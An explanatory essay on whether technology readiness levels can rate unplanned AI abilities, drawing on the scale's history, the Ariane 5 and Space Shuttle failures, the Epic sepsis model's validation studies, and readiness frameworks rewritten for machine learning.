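# Do technology readiness levels fit AI abilities that nobody set out to build?

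## Readiness levels and the assumptions behind them

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a rating from 1 to 9 of how mature a technology is. The scale runs from level 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in real operation. Space agencies, defence ministries and research funders use the ratings to decide whether a technology is mature enough to fund further, buy, or put on a spacecraft.

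The technology readiness level (TRL) scale developed around things that engineers set out to make, such as engines, sensors and solar panels. Some recent AI models have abilities that their developers say they never trained for. For example, a company may train a model to be broadly useful and then find that it can write software for breaking into other computers. People planning for such an ability will want to know how mature it is, and the TRL is the most widely used measure of maturity. Whether it fits these abilities depends on what its designers and users assume.

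### Where the scale came from

A NASA researcher drew up the first readiness scale in 1974, but its seven levels had no formal definitions until 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Héder's *From NASA to EU* (2017) traces the scale to a problem at NASA, where research groups kept producing technology that space missions did not adopt. The successful handovers were those where researchers had brought the technology close to flight readiness. A common scale let researchers and mission planners discuss how proven a technology was. It also let NASA develop technology before any particular mission needed it, because engineers could now show progress without tying it to a mission.

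In the late 1980s, John Mankins of NASA added two more levels for complete systems. His white paper, *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995), is the source of most later versions and gave all nine levels a definition, an example and a typical cost. In 1999, Congress's auditors, the GAO, applied the scale to defence programmes that had overrun. The Comanche helicopter had entered development with its engine and rotor at level 5 and its avionics at level 3. Its costs doubled, although GAO concedes that changes of scope and funding contributed. The auditors told the Defense Department to buy nothing below level 7, and from 2001 the department required TRLs in all its new procurement programmes.

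The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a standard version in 2013. By then an expert group had recommended that the European Union use it for many kinds of research. From 2014, the calls for proposals in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, specified the levels at which projects should start and finish. A project on paper-based electronics, for instance, had to start at level 3 and aim for level 5.

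All these bodies use the level to make decisions such as whether to pay for the next stage, whether to buy the new component or an older one, and whether to fly it. Under US law, for example, a major weapons programme may not enter full-scale development until an official has certified, after an independent review, that its developers have demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment.

Some evidence suggests that the practice helps. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those that had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget, while the others overran their development costs by 32% on average and their schedules by 20 months. The paper also cites work that found no significant link between holding a formal assessment and how well a programme turned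 out, so the maturity itself may matter more than the assessment.

The favourable studies measure cost and delay, but not how well the technology works in use. The auditors' list of successes includes the solar array of Hughes's HS-702 satellite, which was at level 6 when the programme began and had no cost growth or delay. Fahimian and Behdinan (2017) report in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design* that after launches between 1999 and 2001, the arrays lost power in orbit and insurance claims for six spacecraft came to $1.04 billion. They blame the episode on doing arithmetic with TRLs, which seems far-fetched. A simpler reading is that a programme can finish on time and on budget and still deliver a faulty part.

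### The nine levels

Work at levels 1 to 4 takes place in the laboratory, at levels 5 and 6 in a simulation of real conditions, and at levels 7 to 9 in real conditions. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) use this grouping in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, a report for the European Commission. A satellite solar panel made from a new light-sensitive material can illustrate all nine levels. The example for level 5 comes from Mankins, and the others follow from his definitions.

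| Level | Mankins's definition | The solar panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | A laboratory measures how well the new material turns light into current. |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | Engineers propose it for satellites, without evidence yet that it would work there. |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental critical function and/or characteristic proof-of-concept | Small samples reach the output that calculation predicted. |
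| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in laboratory environment | Engineers wire several cells to a power regulator on a workbench, and the pieces work together. |
| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validation in relevant environment | A fabricated array, with power supplies and supporting structure, works in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight. |
| 6 | System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A representative model of the whole panel unfolds and delivers power in the chamber. |
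| 7 | System prototype demonstration in a space environment | A prototype at or near full size works in orbit. |
| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | The actual panel, on the actual satellite, passes its tests and gets clearance to fly. |
| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" through successful mission operations | The panel powers the satellite on its mission. |

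At the laboratory levels, a breadboard is a rough assembly of parts that shows whether a design works, without the shape or finish of the final product.

The step from level 4 to level 5 depends on what counts as a "relevant environment", and official definitions of that term differ. GAO defines it as a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real operation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, describing level 5, require only typical conditions, "not necessarily stressing". A panel tested in average heat and cold but not at the extremes could therefore reach level 5 under the European definition but not under the American one. Sometimes no simulation is adequate. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Its success depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together, so even level 6 requires a flight.

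The operational environment is the real setting, with all the demands the final system must meet there. Getting a technology into it is expensive. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who found that most projects reach level 6 before they have committed a tenth of their total funds. Many technologies skip the orbital prototype at level 7, which Mankins reserves for parts that are both risky and critical to the mission. Level 9 can come quickly, since Mankins judges it by the repair of problems that turn up after launch, over perhaps thirty days.

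Some level numbers have also changed meaning between versions of the scale. According to *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017) from ECSS, the European space-standards body, ISO added a level 5 for tests on reduced-scale models, moved Mankins's levels 5 and 6 up by one, and dropped his level 7. An ISO level 7 therefore does not always require a flight. The European Commission's wording is closer to NASA's, and its level 7 still requires a prototype in the operational environment.

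### How an assessment works

A readiness assessment is the formal review that assigns a technology readiness level (TRL). NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes a TRL at its most basic as an account of an item's performance history. Reviewers must therefore establish what the developers have demonstrated and under what conditions.

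GAO divides a readiness assessment into five steps. First, the organisation plans the review and picks a team independent of the developers. The team then selects the critical technologies, which are those that are new or used in a new way and that the system needs to meet its requirements. Next, it compares test reports and other records with the definition of each level. It then writes up the ratings with the evidence for them. Finally, managers act on the ratings, perhaps by delaying the programme or switching to a more mature technology.

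Assigning a readiness level takes a good deal of judgement. NASA acknowledges that reviewers must decide, for example, whether an object is close enough to a prototype to count as one. An engineering manager at John Deere, the tractor maker, told Olechowski and colleagues that people who favour a technology will always rate it higher than everybody else. The usual remedy is independent review, but applicants for EU research funding declare their own level, according to EURAXESS, the European Commission's website for researchers. Héder expects this to lead to confusion and abuse, because few fields outside space and weapons have agreed on what evidence a level requires.

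A system with many parts takes the level of its least mature part. In NASA's example, one element at level 2 puts the whole system at level 2, and a system whose parts have never worked together rates lower than any of them. Engineers complain about this rule. A manager at the oil company BP told Olechowski and colleagues about a blowout preventer, the device that seals a well in an emergency, that dropped to level 3 because some new valves hadn't been tested under the sea. Testing the valves in a pressure chamber would have raised them to level 5 with little effort. The level was correct, but management couldn't tell from it how little work remained. Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, had already proposed a separate rating for how hard the remaining work would be.

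Taking the minimum is legitimate because TRLs are ordinal, meaning they only give an order. Fahimian and Behdinan point out that letters would work as well as numbers, and that level 8 is not four times as mature as level 2. The distances between levels also vary. In the NASA aeronautics projects they examined, one type of engine seal took six years to get from level 5 to level 6, while a thermal barrier took about ten weeks.

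Averaging TRLs is meaningless because an average requires equal distances between levels, and an ordinal scale gives only their order. Suppose system A has parts at levels 2 and 8, and system B has parts at levels 4 and 5. A averages 5 and B averages 4.5, so A ranks higher. Now relabel levels 2, 4, 5 and 8 as 2, 10, 11 and 12. The order is the same, so no ordinal information has changed, but A now averages 7 and B averages 10.5, so B ranks higher. Comparing the minimums avoids this problem, because B's weakest part ranks above A's under any relabelling that keeps the order.

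In *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, Kujawski (2010) criticizes an index that multiplies TRLs by ratings of how well the parts connect, then averages the results. One of his examples has three technologies at levels 9, 6 and 6, with one connection rated 1 on a separate nine-level scale. The index comes out at 0.52 out of 1, a middling score that hides the bad connection. Kujawski would instead report the two minimums, 6 for the technologies and 1 for the connections. Brian Sauser, one of the index's developers, replied that it was working well for its customers as a management tool. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that the index can hide a bad connection.

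### Five assumptions

Mankins and the later handbooks do not list their premises, but the definitions and the procedure imply five of them.

1. Someone has specified the function wanted. Mankins has even basic research aim at "identified goals", and the programmes that GAO considers all start from a set of performance requirements. NASA did loosen the tie to particular missions, but a solar cell without a mission is still a solar cell, and its makers know that it should produce electricity.

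2. Engineers build the technology in stages and test each stage before going on to the next. GAO describes each level as a demonstration closer to the final form and setting than the one before. This assumption was never watertight. ECSS allows developers to skip levels, and the European association of research and technology organisations objects, in EARTO's *The TRL Scale as a R&I Policy Tool*, that the scale leaves out the feedback by which later work sends innovators back to earlier questions.

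3. The builder knows what the item can do. No handbook states this, probably because for a radiator or a valve it hardly needs stating. But reviewers can only rate functions that somebody has thought to test, and the procedure relies on the developer to supply the requirements and much of the evidence. A function missing from the file gets no level at all.

4. A low level means that people cannot yet use the technology in the world. This is how managers read a low number, and for their purposes it is a sensible reading. Strictly, though, a TRL records demonstrations. A low one establishes that nobody has shown the item working under realistic conditions, which is a weaker claim than that it would not work there.

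5. A level holds only for the environment in which the tests took place. Here the handbooks are explicit. NASA drops a proven item to level 5, at least at first, when its surroundings or the system around it change, and ECSS warns that a level 9 in one application may be a level 4 in another. Héder adds that the environment can change while the technology stands still. His example is SHA-1, a method of computing a digital fingerprint for a file. It was secure when it came out, but by 2015 about $100,000 of rented computing power was enough to forge a match. For information technology, he concludes, a level means little without a named environment and a date.

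### General models and side-effect abilities

A general model is an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, most of which nobody specified in advance. Training usually starts from an enormous collection of text and computer code, often with images as well. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, commonly many billions of them. It predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This repeats across the whole collection. The only goal in this first phase is prediction, and the model may pick up any skill that improves it. In a later phase the developer does choose goals, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests.

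A side-effect ability is one that a model gains from this general training without being trained for it specifically. The most important case here is the software exploit, code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended. Programmers routinely find and repair flaws, so a developer who trains a model to do that work well may also end up with a model that can attack. It is hard to say whether a model was trained specifically to exploit flaws, because practice at repairing them is already close to practice at exploiting them. Outsiders who want to know what a model practised on also often have little to go on except the developer's account.

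Researchers often call such abilities "emergent", a word with three senses that need not go together. It can mean that nobody planned the ability. It can mean that the ability appears abruptly, with scores staying near zero as developers train larger models and then jumping. Or it can mean that nobody could have predicted the ability from measurements on smaller models. An unplanned ability might improve smoothly enough to be predicted by extending a trend line, and an ability that developers had pursued for years might appear abruptly. Side-effect abilities are unplanned by definition, but only measurement can show whether they are also abrupt or unpredictable. Each sense casts doubt on a different assumption behind the scale. An unplanned ability had no specified function (assumption 1), an abrupt one may leave no intermediate stages to test (assumption 2), and an unpredictable one may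 go unnoticed by its own developers (assumption 3).

AI developers have their own tool for hazardous abilities, the dangerous-capability threshold. This is a level of ability, for example at helping a novice to make a biological weapon. Once a model reaches that level, or may have reached it, the developer must put stated safeguards in place. Developers use the threshold to decide whether to release or keep using a model, and with what protections. In a readiness assessment, the usual worry is relying on something that turns out not to work, so a solar panel's level stays low if evidence is missing. With a hazardous ability, the worry is that it does work, so missing evidence is not reassuring.

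A reviewer could still try to give such an ability a TRL. If some of the five assumptions fail, the rating might be awkward to assign but still sound enough to use. Other failures might lead the reviewer to assign a low rating that is correct by the definitions, even though people can already use the ability to do damage. Which assumptions fail for side-effect abilities, and does that matter for the decisions people want the rating to support?

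## Flight-proven systems that failed: Ariane 5 and the Space Shuttle

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) can mislead even when engineers chose the function, built the item in stages and proved it in use. On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight because of a guidance unit that had worked well on an older rocket, Ariane 4. The US Space Shuttle had completed 24 flights when Challenger broke up in 1986. Nobody is known to have given either system a TRL before it failed, so any level assigned now is a retrospective judgement.

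### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5's inertial reference system measured the rocket's direction and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. It sent the results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the system's design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, especially its software.

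About 30 seconds after lift-off, this software tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, but the number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for such an integer. The number came from a calculation that aligns the unit before launch, and it depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, whose trajectory had always kept the number within range.

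The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

The rocket carried an identical backup unit, which ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. A duplicate protects against random faults, such as a broken component, because these rarely affect both units at once, but it doesn't protect against a design error that both units share. The specification nevertheless treated any software error like a hardware fault and required the unit to stop its processor. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight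 data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load.

The alignment calculation had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, because the rocket's launch preparation was different from Ariane 4's. On Ariane 4, engineers had kept the calculation running for about 40 seconds of flight so that they could resume the countdown after a late hold without a realignment of 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. The board presumes that the project kept it on Ariane 5 because nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

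Tests could have revealed the fault. The supplier had tested the guidance unit under environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 would impose, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements. The project also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it had decided to use a software stand-in for the unit, partly because it considered the real one fully qualified already. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

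### Would the heritage rule have caught it?

Engineers call equipment that has flown before "heritage" equipment. Based on its Ariane 4 record, the guidance unit was at level 9. Under NASA's heritage rule, an item drops to level 5 in a new setting. If analysis shows that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones, it can return to 6 or 7, but not to 9. The European handbook (ECSS, 2017), written two decades after the accident, is more detailed. An item keeps its level if the new operational environment is no more severe than the old. It drops to 5 or 6 if that environment has changed beyond what the earlier assessment covered, and to 4 at most if the relevant environment has changed as well.

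The answer depends on whether reviewers would have counted the trajectory as part of the environment. They should have, because ECSS defines an operational environment as the "natural and induced conditions" that constrain an item. The unit would then have lost its level 9 rating, which would have undermined the 1992 argument that it needed no further testing. But reviewers who thought of the environment as heat and vibration would have seen that the unit had passed harsher tests than Ariane 5 required, and might have kept it at level 9. Even a drop to level 5 would only have led to more tests, designed by people who had already left the trajectory out of the requirements. The rule would have made someone ask what had changed, which would have improved the odds of finding the fault, but applying it could not have shown that horizontal velocity was the change that mattered.

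Some engineers would go further than the heritage rule for software. Speece and Lewis (2013), in *Objective Reuse of Heritage Products*, a guide from the Aerospace Corporation, which advises US military space programmes, write that reused software should be "essentially treated as new". Physical limits restrict the states hardware can enter, but software in a new system receives new inputs and can enter states nobody has seen. Speece and Lewis therefore give past performance little or no weight when choosing software to reuse, and consider instead how well the engineers understand it. Their scoring method for heritage equipment has up to 177 criteria and covers only hardware. Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) also leave software maturity out of NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide*, and refer readers to the agency's software requirements.

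The same guide gives the first flight of a new launch vehicle as an example of a level 7 test, after which engineers may change the design. By that standard, a TRL would have been accurate for Ariane 5 as a whole, which had never flown, and misleading only for the guidance unit. Misjudging the unit's readiness was enough to lose the rocket, because the unit's good record was one of the reasons for leaving it out of the simulations.

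### The Space Shuttle

The US government declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, after four flights. By then the Shuttle arguably met the definition of TRL 9, though "operational" is not itself a TRL. Four flights are weak evidence of safety. If one flight in ten ended in disaster, the chance of four safe flights in a row would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A level 9 rating means that a system has worked, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often the system will fail.

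Challenger broke up because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed, and its seven astronauts died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

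Estimates for the main engines alone were just as far apart. NASA's managers put the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his estimate on the engines' record of some 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, with only three in the second half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, that works out to a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems that engineers already knew about and had not solved.

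The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger could not support the managers' figure, because even with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights was about 79%. NASA retired the fleet in 2011 after losing two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

The successful flights also made it easier to ignore warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on earlier missions, and officials treated each safe return as a reason to accept the same damage on the next flight. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, which officials called a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of a problem that nobody fully understood.

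In 2003 foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and the Shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Implications for the Future of Human Space Flight* (2003) that Shuttle flights "must be viewed as a developmental activity". The board's executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, lists tight resources, schedule pressure and the "mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organisational causes. Elsewhere the board observes that rockets fail on 2 to 5% of flights, whatever their design or country of origin.

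Calling a vehicle "operational" affects how people treat anomalies. An unexpected crack that would need explaining during development can look like a repair job once the vehicle is operational. Feynman had described such a shift in 1986, in the handling of cracks in the main engines' turbine blades. Officials stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete fracture, which turned a safety problem into a maintenance problem. He accepted that they might be right, but did not think anyone knew that the cracks would always grow slowly enough.

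### What engineers find wrong with the scale

The complaints from BP and John Deere come from interviews by Olechowski and colleagues, who spoke to 19 people at seven organisations and sorted their answers into 15 challenges. Several concern the connections between parts, because assessors usually rate each component separately. A BP technology manager with 18 years in the industry blamed many of its big mistakes on poor management of interfaces. Other interviewees found the definitions too loose. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier described reviews where one person wanted a physical test and another thought a simulation would do. A product lead at Google, like the BP manager with the valves, wanted to know how much work remained. Even NASA staff were still debating whether replacing one small part of a level 9 vehicle lowers the level of the whole vehicle.

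*A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) ranked challenges by how critical respondents considered them, using 113 complete responses to a questionnaire that was sent to about 5,370 members of a society of systems engineers and also posted online. Each respondent saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each. Every challenge appeared five times, so its score (times picked as most critical minus times picked as least critical) could range from −5 to +5.

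| Challenge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Integration of components into a system | 1.83 |
| Maturity of the interfaces between components | 1.47 |
| Changed components or environment | 1.30 |
| No measure of the whole system's maturity | 0.88 |
| Effort needed to reach the next level | 0.26 |
| Subjectivity of the assessment | 0.15 |
| Visual presentation of the results | −2.67 |

The respondents were a small, self-selected group, and 61% worked in aerospace or defence. They ranked items from the researchers' list by how critical each seemed rather than how much damage it had done. Still, their top three concerns all appear in the Ariane accident. The guidance unit passed its own tests but not in combination with the rest of the rocket, the main computer could not distinguish the unit's diagnostic data from flight data, and the trajectory was new.

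### Faults of the scale or faults of use

A defender of the scale can reply that people misused it in these cases. A properly documented TRL comes with the evidence behind it and the environment in which it holds. Nobody who read that documentation would carry a level 9 over from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, or take four safe flights as proof of a low failure rate. NASA's training slides for mission leaders support this reply. In them, NASA (2021) warns that defining a system by its TRL can be "deceptive and misleading", and that a description of the system's state matters at least as much as the number. NASA also tells users of heritage equipment to ask whether the environment, interfaces, intended use and mission length are the same as before.

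Organisations may also get better at using the scale with experience. Among the seven that Olechowski and colleagues compared, those with moderate experience reported the most challenges, while NASA, which has used the scale longest, reported only a few. Seven organisations are weak evidence for this, though, and Google also reported few challenges, perhaps because it had only just started using the scale.

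The reply deals well with some of the complaints. Clearer definitions should reduce disagreement between assessors, and NASA (2023) explains that it rewrote its guidance partly because people could interpret the old definitions differently. A separate rating can cover the remaining effort. NASA has one, although Olechowski and colleagues found that such ratings were not popular in industry. The Shuttle's managers misread a flight record, which they could have done without any scale.

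The reply is weaker for Ariane 5. To apply the heritage rule correctly, reviewers must know which differences between the old and new conditions matter, and a TRL doesn't help them find out. The project wasn't generally careless. The inquiry board praised the quality of its engineering and documents, and the partners had jointly agreed which variables to protect. But they were wrong about what their software would do on a trajectory it had never flown. If someone had asked them whether the old flight record still applied, they could have said yes in good faith.

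## A hospital sepsis alarm and the readiness scales rewritten for machine learning

A program that gives doctors poor warnings can stay in use for years because its failures are less obvious than a rocket explosion. Patients fall ill and recover for many reasons, and few people count the cases the program missed. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had tested it properly.

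The model estimates whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a reaction to infection so severe that organs start to fail. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems released the model in 2018. More than half of US hospitals use the company's medical-records software.

### How well the alarm worked

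Version 1 combines weighted facts from a patient's record into a risk score and updates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets the threshold score that triggers an alert. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 adults during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The researchers measured how well the scores separated these patients from the rest using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't.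 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. If staff had reassessed patients at every alert to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case. Doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the septic patients the model missed. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

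In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUC figures. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after the intervention. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

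Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also pointed to the 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold does affect the number of alerts, but the AUC takes every possible threshold into account, so no other choice would have improved on 0.63. The model already missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. It also flagged about 38 patients for each of the 183.

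Epic had better evidence from Prisma Health in South Carolina, where a study of 11,500 patients linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Fewer deaths matter more than a high AUC, and an alarm that predicts poorly might still help by making staff more alert. But the reduction could have had other causes, such as a general effort to treat sepsis faster.

Michigan researchers later examined the timing of the predictions for 77,000 adult patients. Over the whole hospital stay the AUC was 0.87, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that the model was detecting the doctors' own suspicions. When a doctor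 who fears sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, those orders enter the record and raise the score, so the alarm is correct but gives the doctor no new information.

### Version 2

Epic had started work on version 2 of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Version 2 uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

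Version 2 of the sepsis model is clearly better than version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Across those systems, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Version 2 lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so its predictions don't just reflect suspicions doctors already had.

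False alarms are still common. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 out of 100 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't just copy another's setting. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before the blood count that the model relies on, so staff had no usable warning for them.

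The measured accuracy also depends on how researchers define sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts hospital group without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a definition designed for public-health surveillance. The Sepsis-3 figure fell to 0.75 for predictions made before doctors ordered a lactate test, which is an early sign that they suspect sepsis.

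How researchers count predictions can matter even more. Most studies judge the model once per patient. For patients with sepsis, they may use the highest score from the hours just before it began, which leaves out any false alarms earlier in the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays both per patient and per prediction. Version 2's AUC was 0.86 per patient but fell to 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

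Many hospitals mute the alarm for some hours after an alert to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones. However, they tested the model without retraining it on local data. In the study of four health systems, the retrained versions did better on individual predictions, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

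By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

### What level wide use would suggest

Going by deployment alone, a reviewer in early 2021 would probably have put version 1 at TRL 9, because the finished product was in daily use at hundreds of hospitals. Mankins's definition requires "successful" operations, so a strict reviewer could have asked for proof of success. The software was successful in one sense, since it calculated its scores on schedule and delivered its alerts, but the number of hospitals using it doesn't show whether those alerts gave doctors useful information.

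Hundreds of hospitals used the model, but many of them already had Epic's record system, and Wong, Otles and colleagues attribute the model's spread to easy integration and loose federal regulation. If each hospital installs a program because it is easy to install and because others have it, the number of users is weak evidence that it works well. Hospitals also had no simple way to notice a failure. When the alarm stayed silent, a doctor often caught the sepsis anyway, and when it went off after the doctor had acted, the alarm still seemed correct.

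A careful test at one hospital would not have settled whether the alarm worked at others. A study of nine hospitals found that version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. So two hospitals with the same software can count as different environments for a TRL.

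### Three repairs

Several groups have rewritten the readiness scale for machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from data rather than from programmers. Such a program can have correct code and still fail if the data were unsuitable or conditions have changed since training.

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, drew on their experience in spacecraft engineering and machine learning. They kept the idea of stages but added a level 0 for pure theory, making ten levels. Developers may start with small or artificial datasets, but by level 4 they must use real data from the intended setting and switch from research measures to ones that matter to users, such as the number of false positives.

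A project must pass a review to leave each level, and the review panel grows as the project advances. The head of the research team reviews level 0 alone, engineers join at level 3, and the panel at level 8 represents everyone with a stake in the product. A document called a TRL Card records the project's data, assumptions and known weaknesses. For instance, the card for a program that analyses images of brain tissue notes the assumption that the program will be used on images from exactly the same sensor as its training images. A similar note about the horizontal velocity assumed in its software would have given the Ariane 5 team something to check.

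Projects can also move backwards, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. Researchers who find at level 2 that an idea needs more theory can return to an earlier level, and changing any component of a released system sends the system back to level 7 or lower. Before release, at level 8, developers may run the system in "shadow mode", on live data but without anyone acting on its results. After release, at level 9, they must watch for changes in the incoming data and in how the data relate to the outcome the system predicts. Reviews continue for as long as people use the system, whereas the original scale ends once a system has been shown to work.

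Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, are more concerned with what a TRL leaves out. Browne is a US Air Force test pilot and Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University. They point out that a military AI system could reach level 7, with a prototype working in the field, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They therefore add five gates, each with a minimum standard:

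- **Alignment:** the system's behaviour is consistent with its commanders' goals, legal limits and ethical constraints.
- **Justified confidence:** tests across many conditions, including hostile ones, give good reason to rely on it.
- **Governance:** named people are responsible for it, keep track of its versions and monitor it in use.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data cover the conditions it will meet. A drone's vision system trained only on summer images would rate low for winter.
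- **Human readiness:** operators know what it can and cannot do, and neither trust it blindly nor ignore it.

Browne and Bailey acknowledge that these gates have weaknesses. Nobody can prove complete alignment, thorough testing may take thousands of simulated missions, and governance can turn into box-ticking. They would also let commanders field a system that fell short on one gate if the need were urgent and the shortfall known, so the framework is closer to a checklist for making a decision than to a measurement.

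An earlier paper, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024), set out the same gates as a readiness scale. Hypothetical systems with high TRLs often fell short on that scale, and a commercially mature product at TRL 9 could rate as low as 1. These results show how strict the new rules are, but showing that a low rating predicts trouble would require real systems with known outcomes.

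In *RAIL*, the most recent attempt to fix the scales, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) try to make the rating almost mechanical. They combine Lavin and colleagues' levels, the European Commission's version of the TRL for AI, and an older set of ratings for data and algorithms into one nine-level scale. A project's starting level depends on the most realistic setting in which it has demonstrably worked.

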